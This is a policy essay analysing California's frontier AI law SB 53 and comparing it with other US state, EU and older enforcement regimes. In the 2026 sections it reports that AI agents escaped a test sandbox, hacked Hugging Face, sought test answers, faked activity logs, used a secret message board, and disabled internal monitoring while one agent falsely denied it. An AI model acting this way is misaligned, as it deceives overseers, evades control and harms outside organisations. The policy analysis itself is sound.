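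The demand for evidence is easier to defend. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the most advanced models, and they reported in June 2025. But SB 53 departs from their report in at least two ways. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the experts had emphasised independent evaluation, but legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill. Business groups pointed out that the experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size, which SB 53 uses.

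Newsom wrote that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors". The maximum penalty in the law he signed is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the developer of a newly trained model could have faced a penalty of $10 million or more for a first violation that caused harm.

### SB 53, step by step

The new law regulates "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

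A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported estimates that only a few models then exceeded the computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major companies to cross it soon. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent it on training a model, but still had little revenue, would have only the lighter duties.

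A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies
- its use of outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages risks from using its own models internally

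The law does not prescribe any thresholds or safeguards. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can apparently start following the new version before publishing it.

Developers must publish a *transparency report* with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside involvement. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from using models internally.

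Developers of any size have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. If thieves copied a model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

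The one exception to the harm requirement is deception by a model. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the example of a model that lies about how well its safeguards against helping with biological weapons work.

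The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of these incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover outside testers the company hires.

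Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, and only from large developers. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The law does not specify how to count violations.

The two bills differ in these respects:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
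| Detail in the plan | Enough for an outsider to check compliance | No specific level of detail |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, usually only after harm |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

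### Breaking the plan and running a risk

SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks or making materially false or misleading statements about following them. Developers of any size may not mislead people about catastrophic risks from their models. A statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The law does not limit how much risk a developer may take. Suppose a framework lets the chief executive release a dangerous model whenever he thinks its benefits outweigh its risks. If he honestly reaches that conclusion and the company describes its assessment accurately, the release does not violate the framework, even if most experts would consider the risk reckless. Other laws, such as those on negligence, might still apply. The statement that safety depends partly on developers taking due care appears only in the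 law's findings, which are not binding.

An employee of that company would be protected from retaliation if she reported the danger to the attorney general, because the whistleblower rules cover serious dangers as well as violations. But if the company had followed its framework and met its other duties, the attorney general could not penalise it under SB 53 for creating the danger.

### Two developers after the same incident

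Two hypothetical large developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. In its framework, Alder promises not to release a model that can help novices make chemical weapons until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's safeguards block at least 99% of dangerous test requests. In its own framework, Birch promises "appropriate testing" and safeguards that senior managers consider sufficient.

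Both companies discover that their model can help novices. Both test their safeguards themselves, find that they block 95% of dangerous requests, and release the model anyway. Before the release, Birch's managers discuss the result and decide that 95% is sufficient. Some months later, each model helps an attacker make a poison gas that seriously injures 60 people. Both companies report the incident within 15 days.

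Alder broke its framework by releasing the model below its own threshold and without an outside test. If its transparency report claimed that it had followed the framework, Alder probably also made a false statement. A court that counted three violations could fine Alder up to $3 million. Birch took the same risk with the same result, but it followed its framework.

The framework must describe how Birch defines and assesses its thresholds, and the attorney general could argue that "appropriate testing" is too vague to count as a description. A court might agree. The attorney general could also have a case if the managers ignored their own doubts or if Birch publicly exaggerated the strength of its safeguards. But the statute gives courts little guidance on how much detail a framework needs.

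Under SB 1047, the companies' legal positions would have been more similar. Birch would have broken the rule that a protocol must be specific enough for an outsider to check. The attorney general could have argued that both companies failed to take reasonable care, whatever their protocols allowed, and could have asked a court to block the releases beforehand.

Alder could also have avoided violating its framework under SB 53. Before the release, it could have lowered its threshold to 95%, dropped the outside test, and published the change with a justification within 30 days. Journalists and customers might have noticed and objected, which would have put some pressure on Alder to improve its safeguards. That pressure depends on the original plan being precise enough for outsiders to tell that the company has lowered its standards.

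Real frameworks contain both kinds of promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company promises that, for major deployments, it will publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing the model. An outsider can check whether it has done so. OpenAI also promises information about safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of its more dangerous models, but it may redact or summarise this information "where necessary". A prosecutor would find a breach of this second promise much harder to prove.

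### The argument over self-written rules

Supporters can point out that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write detailed rules for every developer. That is the usual argument for management-based regulation, as in food safety, but SB 53 does not provide for the regular inspections that food safety rules do.

Publishing safety plans may help because researchers can compare developers, and legislators can learn what good practice looks like. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer, as an example of what happens when companies keep their research on risks to themselves. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment while giving the state information about risks as they emerge.

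SB 53 also makes developers' promises enforceable. Wiener's office says the law turns voluntary commitments into legal requirements and creates a level playing field. Anthropic's letter of support similarly argued that competition could tempt developers to reduce their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more powerful. The law helps deter a company from quietly ignoring its plan to save time, but the company can still openly weaken the plan.

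Anthropic wrote in the same letter that the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. If so, full compliance might change little at first. However, some large technology companies spent millions on a late campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. They may have expected the duties to be costly, or feared that stricter laws would follow.

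The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law is a step towards transparency, but objects that it has no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems from January, but the scheme is voluntary (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

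A more basic problem is that the law gives developers a reason to write vague plans, since Alder is exposed to a fine only because its plan was specific. A $3 million fine is small for a company that earns billions, which weakens this incentive but also means the fine may not deter Alder from breaking its promise. A precise plan can also earn the trust of business customers and of employees who care about safety. It is hard to predict from the law's text how these pressures will balance.

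SB 1047 required companies to have an objective plan but didn't set every threshold in it. Legislators could have kept that requirement in SB 53 even if they didn't know enough to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Companies could still have chosen weak standards, but it would have been much easier to see what those standards were and enforce them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix violations. They also thought 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident. The law partly addresses these objections by basing the fine on the severity of the violation and letting a company add to its incident report later.

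### What the law's supporters promised

If the law's aim is transparency, the gap between its aim and its requirements is fairly small. It is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and in the last finding legislators declare their intent "to create more transparency". They also acknowledge that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, which partly addresses Newsom's worry about a false sense of security.

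Even so, developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must generally explain why. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents each year to the legislature and the governor, but only in anonymous, combined form. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report could show criminals how to repeat an attack.

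Other findings are more ambitious. One is that reporting is needed for the "protection of the public", and another is that the law aims to address potential catastrophic risk. The law falls considerably short of those aims, because a developer can comply fully and still release a very dangerous model. It also substitutes a different test, because the attorney general checks whether a company followed its plan instead of whether its model was safe.

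Wiener's public statements about SB 53 varied. His office said that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Its summary of the incidents that companies must report includes "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Yet if a model gave someone a workable recipe for a nerve agent and the police arrested him before he used it, the developer would probably not have to report it, because nobody had suffered harm. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener described the law as putting guardrails in place "to understand and reduce risk".

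Newsom promised the most for the law. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that it would establish state oversight of advanced AI and empower California "to act quickly to protect public safety". The incident reports may help officials respond to an emergency, but the law does not authorise them to stop a release or order a developer to install better safeguards. Newsom also wrote that California was "protecting our residents today", although the law did not take effect for another three months. On another occasion, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, he said more modestly that the bill "does a little, not enough".

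According to *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* (Micheli, 2025), signing messages in California are not binding, but state agencies and the legislature generally follow them. In his signing message, Newsom asked legislators to align the law with any future federal standards while keeping its protections. He did not ask them to restore the audits or give officials the power to stop a dangerous release.

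## The first year of laws built on published safety plans

On 21 July 2026, less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The company had published a safety plan, as the law requires, but state officials said it did not have to report the hack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under two much older laws.

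### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). They disagreed about a passage in OpenAI's safety plan that covers models with strong hacking abilities. The Midas Project thought the passage required extra safeguards against any such model acting on its own, while OpenAI thought it required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

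The next accusation concerned a more definite promise. In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its new plan for SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model for four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would then give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

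OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the safety reports published with these models mentions a tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times this year.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not cover loss of control, so the older assessment can't fully replace the new one.

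OpenAI could argue that it promised to assign tiers, not to publish them. But SB 53 required it to publish a summary of any assessment it made of the catastrophic risk of losing control of a new model. If it did not assess that risk, it seems to have skipped a step in its own plan.

The Midas Project found the problem by comparing public documents, which is how supporters of published plans hoped the law would work. The comparison was possible because OpenAI had promised something specific. The attorney general has not announced a case over the missing tiers.

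### Why OpenAI did not have to report the hack

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but nobody was physically hurt.

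At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law mostly covers incidents that have already harmed someone, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

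The first reason is sound, and legislators had chosen that result. According to a California Legislature analysis, the last changes to SB 53 limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The second reason is more doubtful. The law's rule on models that deceive their developers applies even without harm, and it exempts only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, and the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the deception if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state could reasonably answer that cheating on a test fell far short of that threshold. A critic could reply that agents able to break into one company and hide the evidence could do the same to a hospital or a power grid.

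Senator Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because SB 1047's reporting duty applied to incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm occurred. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack increased that risk.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident publicly, so a legal duty to report it might have made little difference to what the public learned. SB 53's 15-day limit, counted from that announcement, would have given OpenAI until 5 August to tell the state. Mandatory reports matter more for incidents that a company would prefer not to announce.

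| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | No, according to Mission Local | Reuters reported it months later |
| OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July | No, according to state officials | Both companies announced it within days |
| OpenAI agents disabled monitoring inside the company | Possibly | OpenAI announced it in October |

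The October case comes closest to the law's category of deception. The agents were doing ordinary work for OpenAI, not taking a test. One of them falsely denied having weakened the company's monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.

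Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the reports are confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

The state's other possible source of information is the summaries that large developers send it about the risks of using their own models internally. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's page for these reports, developers send them every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Officials could have learned about unreliable agents from a summary before the hack, but only if OpenAI had assessed that danger and judged it potentially catastrophic.

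A spokesperson for the governor said that legislators designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but that is true only in a limited sense. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, legislators had removed the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation, so widening the list of reportable incidents would probably take another bill.

In August, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law before its models hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

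### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September. At the end of that month, he demanded information from OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

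The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as legal grounds under its title, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, and California has had a law against it since 1872.

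The accusation of deception is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27.

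OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and he pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards since the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reports and safeguards may affect what a court orders OpenAI to do, but they would be a weak defence if the company had misdescribed its testing.

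SB 53 could still play a part in the case. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim of unlawful practice. OpenAI's published plans could also be evidence of what it promised. But Bonta could have made both main accusations, deception and dangerous testing, even if SB 53 had never passed.

Bonta can also seek more under the older laws. SB 53 provides for fines after a violation. Under the two older laws, he is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, but courts can count thousands. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of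 about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

Public nuisance is the less certain claim. California courts accepted it against lead paint makers in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it as too broad in a 2021 case against an opioid maker. OpenAI could argue that the hack harmed one company and not the public. Bonta answers that the same practices put critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

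Bonta objects mainly to tests that he considers dangerous. SB 53's main weakness is that it prohibits a dangerous test only if the developer's own plan rules it out. His choice of laws fits this weakness, but it does not prove that OpenAI complied with SB 53, and he could bring a separate claim later.

### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check what the companies claim. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California should ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

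New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws together because they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September, Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California had given up safety and liability provisions in the process. New York legislators also agreed to weaken their bill before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

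The amendment would make a large difference in a case against Birch, the imaginary developer whose plan let its managers decide which safeguards were sufficient. Under the first version of the law, New York could have argued that releasing a model that helps novices make chemical weapons was an unreasonable risk, whatever Birch's plan allowed. Under the amended law, the state would have to look for a fault in Birch's plan, statements or reports.

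New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days, but the shorter deadline helps only with incidents the law covers. New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to oversee these developers.

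Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack suggests why compulsory audits might matter. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and their work produced much of what the public knows about the hack. They found, for example, that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

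A law can decide what an audit covers instead of leaving that choice to the company, but this alone does not make the audit demanding. If an auditor only compares a developer's conduct with the developer's plan, Birch would probably pass, while a company with a more precise plan might fail. New York City's bias audits had a related problem, since an auditor could calculate every required ratio correctly without learning whether the software treated applicants fairly. The Illinois audits will be most useful if auditors can also object to a plan that is too vague to test.

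### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's rules also involve safety plans that companies write themselves, but the AI Act adds duties that apply whatever the plan contains. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

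Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. The Code names the same four risks as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and also calls for risk tiers. The framework lacks these tiers, which could cause OpenAI problems with regulators in the EU as well as in California.

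A company that follows the Code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and must not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. As in California, the company can choose the level. In the EU, however, the European Commission can argue that the level is too high, because the Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks.

The Code also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53. A developer should send a first report within two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face appears to qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach.

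OpenAI might rely on the Act's exemption for testing before a model's release. KQED reports that the attack involved a version of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, which weakens the argument that the exemption covers that model. However, California's complaint describes the versions in the test as experimental.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, as first passed | New York, from 2027 | EU |
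|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Not prohibited if the plan allows it | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No separate prohibition | Developer must reduce the risk |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

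The EU can fine large companies far more than California can. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million in the EU, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, powers that SB 53 does not give California's officials.

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI announced the hack. The duties had already applied for a year by then, but OpenAI could dispute whether the Commission may fine it for something it did in July. So far, the Commission has used its powers to ask questions. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the companies' reports had not given it a complete count.

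### Anthropic's federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence.

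The power to block a model would go beyond anything in SB 53, but the test is hard to meet. The danger from a powerful model often depends on who will use it and how well its safeguards will hold, and officials may have little evidence of either before its release. Birch's model helped an attacker only after several months. A government lawyer might have been able to prove beforehand that the risk was serious, but would have found it much harder to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

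A high threshold is defensible because an order to withhold a model could cost its developer billions of dollars, and officials could misuse a power that required little proof. Requiring a judge's approval guards against that misuse. Congress could keep this requirement and still choose a less demanding test, such as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard.

The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

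The override's effect depends largely on its new wording. An override limited to laws written specifically for frontier AI could displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits, but it would not affect Bonta's lawsuit, because that rests on laws that apply to every business. A broader override could also affect lawsuits of that kind.

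## Do the gaps predict weak enforcement?

By early December 2026, no fine under New York City's bias-audit law, California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act had become widely known. All three laws leave gaps between their aims and their requirements, but this is not enough to conclude that a wide gap leads to weak enforcement. The lack of fines could also be explained by either of two other features the laws share. Public authorities do nearly all the enforcing, and outsiders often cannot see a violation.

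There are too few AI laws to test this properly, and most of them are new. New York City has enforced its law for a little over three years. SB 53 is eleven months old, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago. The EU's high-risk duties, both of Colorado's laws, New York State's RAISE Act and Illinois's law on audits of AI developers have not taken effect, so they are not evidence either way.

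Two older bodies of law are useful for comparison: Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, and federal discrimination law.

| Law | Gap | Who decides coverage | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who may enforce | Largest penalty | Agency expertise | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audits | Shortfall and substitution | Employer, in practice | Rarely | City | $1,500 per violation, counted daily | Available in the city's technology office, but unused | No public fine or lawsuit |
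| EU bans | Small for the banned uses | Company, then authority | Sometimes | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Varies by country | No widely reported fine |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Some substitution | Mostly a computing threshold | Partly | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Specialist unit with 36 staff in August | Requests for information |
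| California SB 53 | Shortfall and substitution, if the aim is public safety | Computing and revenue thresholds | Plans are public, incident reports are not | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Unclear | None public |
| EU high-risk duties | Shortfall and substitution | Provider, then authority | Rarely | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Varies by country | Not yet in force |
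| Colorado's 2024 Act | Shortfall of uncertain size | Company, then court | Rarely | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | Never tested | Never in force |
| Illinois biometric law | Some substitution | Courts | Usually, by the person scanned | Anyone affected | $5,000 per person | Little needed | More than 1,300 lawsuits from 2022 to 2025 |
| Federal discrimination law | No promise about AI | Courts | Rarely | Federal agencies and applicants | Mainly lost pay in disparate-impact cases | Decades of experience | A few AI cases, including *Mobley v. Workday* |

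### Illinois's biometric law

Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private organisation that collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan must first explain what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get the person's written consent and publish a schedule for destroying the data. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000 if the organisation was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, plus lawyers' fees.

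This duty is fairly narrow. An employer that has a signed form from every worker can keep using a fingerprint clock, and a worker who needs the job will probably sign. So the Act also has a gap, but people have used the Act far more than any authority has used the AI laws.

From 2008 to 2016 there were only about two lawsuits a year under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, according to Duane Morris' *Privacy Class Actions Continue To Proliferate As Plaintiffs Search For Winning Theories*. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court made suing much easier. Stacy Rosenbach had sued the amusement-park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's fingerprints for a season pass. The company argued that he had suffered no actual harm, but the court held that a violation of his rights under the Act was enough to sue. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where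 of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, counted 12 cases in federal courts in 2018 and 173 in 2020.

Some of the settlements were large. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in 2020 over face scans of people in users' photos, and Google agreed to pay $100 million in 2022, according to the law firm Proskauer. TikTok settled for $92 million and McDonald's for $50 million (Hughes Hubbard's *Biometric Privacy Trends in the United States*). In 2025 a court approved a settlement that gave people in a facial-recognition company's database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

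In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court increased companies' potential liability again by ruling that every scan could be a separate violation. A worker who scanned a finger at the start and end of 250 shifts could then claim $1,000 for each of 500 scans, or $500,000. The court recognised that this could ruin companies but left the problem to legislators. In August 2024 they limited each person to one payment for repeated scans by the same method, which would reduce that worker's claim to $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to pending cases (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

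Lawsuits rose from 362 in 2022 to 427 in 2024, then fell about 65% to 150 in 2025 (Duane Morris' *The Landscape Of Privacy Class Actions Continued To Shift*). Class-action settlements fell from $206 million in 2024 to $136.6 million in 2025 (Legal Newsline, 2026). The amendment is an obvious cause but perhaps not the only one. Federal courts received only 13 of these cases in the first quarter of 2024, months before the amendment, compared with a quarterly average of 22 in 2023 (Bloomberg Law's *Federal BIPA Complaints in Q1 Drop to Four-Year Low*, 2024). However, the combined state and federal total rose slightly in 2024.

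The basic duty to inform people and get their consent barely changed throughout this period. The gap between the Act's aim and its requirements therefore cannot explain why lawsuits rose from two a year to 427 and then fell to 150. Court rulings and the amendment changed what people had to prove and how much they could win, and more companies began using the technology.

A private right of action does not guarantee many lawsuits. New York City's biometric law lets customers sue for up to $5,000, but it is much narrower than Illinois's. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed a claim under the city's law because the defendant had allegedly used biometric data but not sold it. Large penalties can also occur without a private right of action. Squire Patton Boggs reports that Google settled with Texas for $1.375 billion in 2025 over several state laws, including a biometric law that only the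 attorney general can enforce.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. Employers use the company's software to collect and screen job applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and had never been hired. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claimed that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, violating laws that Congress passed between 1866 and 2008.

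Workday argued that those laws cover employers, not vendors like itself. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The main federal employment laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor could be an agent if employers had handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. The maker of an ordinary spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used it to filter out all applicants over 40.

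The judge gave the example of a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If the employers did not know about the screening, and the vendor was not their agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. His disparate-impact claims could continue, since they do not require intent.

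The case covers age, disability and a vendor's own liability, all of which New York City's audit law leaves out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite applicants across the country to join the age claim. The standard at this stage was low, because Lin had to decide only whether the applicants had plausibly faced the same policy. More than 15,000 people have joined.

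Most of the major rulings in 2026 also went against Workday. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs the software from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

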